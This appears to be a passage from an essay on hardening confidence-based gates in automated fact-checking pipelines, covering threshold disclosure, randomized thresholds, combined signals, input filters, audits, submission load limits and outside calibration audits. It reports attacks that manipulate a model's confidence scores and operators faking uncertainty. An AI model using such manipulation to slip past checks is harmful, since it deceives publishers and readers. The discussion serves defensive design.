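Disclosing a threshold can even improve behavior. Italy's tax agency predicted how much revenue each small firm should have, and gave firms software that showed them the figure before they filed. Firms that declared at least that much were exempt from certain audits. In *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024) analyzed more than 26 million of these filings. As in Spain, firms bunched at the threshold. From 2011, a reform gave more protection to firms above the threshold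 and promised closer attention to those below it. Firms that had been above it became less honest relative to others, while those that had been below it became more honest. On balance, average reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2% over six years.

Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that the public rule worked better than a secret one would have, but this depends on their economic model, since the reform changed a rule that was already public. Spanish firms avoid scrutiny by declaring less revenue, whereas Italian firms avoid it by declaring more. A publisher could copy the Italian design by giving a lighter check to contributors who attach the original document behind a claim. The easiest way to avoid the deep check would then be to do part of the checker's work. Some people would forge documents, so the publisher would still have to verify a few of them.

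Randomizing the threshold costs little. Suppose the pipeline draws a new confidence threshold between 75% and 95% for each claim, instead of always using 85%. A verdict at 86% confidence, which always passes the fixed threshold, would then pass only 55% of the time. However, the pipeline would sometimes make the wrong choice. It would accept a quarter of verdicts at 80% confidence, where escalating would save $20 on average, and escalate a quarter of those at 90%, where accepting would save $20. If the confidence scores are accurate, the average loss is $5 per verdict at each of these two confidence levels.

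Random thresholds deter people who can nudge a score by a few points, but they don't stop an attack that moves it much further. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an attack cut the average probability that the cheap model assigned to its own answer from 87% to 4%.

### Adding more signals

A gate that combines several signals should be harder to fool, unless one trick shifts them all. In that same test, a score based on the probabilities of all the words in the response fell from 0.86 to 0.49, and agreement among repeated answers fell from 0.55 to 0.30. All three signals came from the same model processing the same manipulated input, so they failed together. Signals from outside the model, such as whether a search found a reliable source or who made the claim, are more likely to hold up.

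Extra signals also produce extra false alarms. If three independent signals each flag 10% of sound verdicts and any one of them can trigger escalation, the pipeline will escalate 27% of its sound verdicts. A flooder could also force escalation by triggering any one of the three signals. Requiring all three would make flooding harder, but someone hiding a false claim would then need to fool only one of them. The choice between these rules depends on which attack the publisher fears more.

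Filtering out suspicious inputs before they reach the gate involves a similar tradeoff. The strongest filter that Sun and colleagues tested stopped about 80% of attacks but also interfered with 45.5% of honest inputs. If 100 of 10,000 submissions were attacks, this filter would stop about 80 attacks and interfere with about 4,500 honest submissions. The mildest filter interfered with only 2% of honest inputs but stopped at most 16% of attacks.

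### Auditing the crowd at the line

Random audits select verdicts regardless of their scores, so nobody can avoid them by changing a score. They deter only people who have something to lose, but they can still reveal gaming, and the Spanish method can help show where to look. Suppose about 200 verdicts normally fall within each percentage point of confidence, but 320 fall in the point just on the accepted side of the threshold. The extra 120 or so are worth investigating, and auditing 50 verdicts from that band would cost $2,000. The excess could be innocent, because models tend to give round numbers, so the publisher should compare the band with the same band in earlier periods. Randomizing the threshold would remove this clue, because verdicts could no longer cluster beside a fixed line.

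However, audits are too slow for claims that do their damage within a day. They also don't help when someone floods checkers with claims, because the sender wants those claims to be checked.

### Limiting the load

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a limit for institutions, such as patent offices and journals, that must review whatever people send them. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, say 100 a week, and carry over whatever they don't finish. Each person may submit a limited number of items. Software also estimates the work each item will take by counting features such as pages and references, without judging the content. It divides each count by the usual figure for the field, treats anything below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results, with weights if some features matter more.

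Suppose a fact-checking dossier contains twice the usual number of claims and four times the usual number of sources. With equal weights, it scores 8 (2 × 4), which is four times the limit if the ordinary limit is 2. In Naito's example of an extra requirement, the submitter would have to wait in person at an office that verifies identity, perhaps for two hours times the excess, or eight hours here. Software can produce 100,000 dossiers almost for free, but a person would have to wait separately for each one.

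Honest heavy users have to wait as well. A small charity that sends in 20 such dossiers a year would spend 160 hours waiting, about a month of one employee's time. A campaign that expects to gain $10,000 from one false dossier could pay someone $240 to wait, at $30 an hour. Naito accepts that rich submitters can pay others to wait for them, and that waiting is especially hard on people who have disabilities or live in remote areas or poor countries. He offers the scheme as proof that such a limit is possible, without recommending it.

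People would also adapt to the count. Naito notes that after the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept their protection just as broad. A limit on the number of submissions, like the two a month that the preprint server arXiv now allows, gives people a reason to make each one longer. In Naito's simulations, work exceeded capacity a median of three years later under the full scheme than with improved review alone. If submitters learned to beat the score within about six years, the scheme usually brought no delay. The input ranges for these simulations are assumptions, because nobody has tried the scheme.

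The cap on hours is the most dependable part. It keeps reviewers from rushing even if the score is useless, but it doesn't stop the backlog from growing. A publisher that adopts a cap should reserve some of the hours for claims its editors choose for their potential harm, so that a flood of other claims can't use up the week.

### Letting outsiders inspect the gate

The operator controls all of these defenses, so none of them restrains it. To detect faked uncertainty, Rabanser and colleagues propose that an outside auditor supply cases with known answers and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence on a group of cases and gets 94% of them right. Either the model is badly calibrated or the operator is faking its uncertainty. To protect trade secrets, the operator runs the test under a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets it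 prove the result is genuine without revealing the model.

On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model, so 1,000 cases would take seven minutes. For a larger image model it took 333 seconds per case, or nearly four days for 1,000 cases. The test also finds nothing if the auditor's cases leave out the affected group. That group made up 2.16% of the data in the credit example, so a random sample of 1,000 cases would include about 22 of its members. The auditor has to suspect which group is being turned away and collect extra cases from it. A bad result doesn't prove intent, because models can be underconfident by accident.

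Calibration tests measure whether a model's scores are accurate, but they don't cover how the operator uses those scores. An operator with a well-calibrated model can still leave certain claims waiting indefinitely, or quietly raise the tolerated chance of error at the end of an expensive quarter. Detecting this requires a dated log of every change to the threshold, along with counts of claims accepted, escalated, declined and still waiting, broken down by topic and submitter. These records are inexpensive to keep, but they restrain the operator only if someone outside the organization can check them against the claims.
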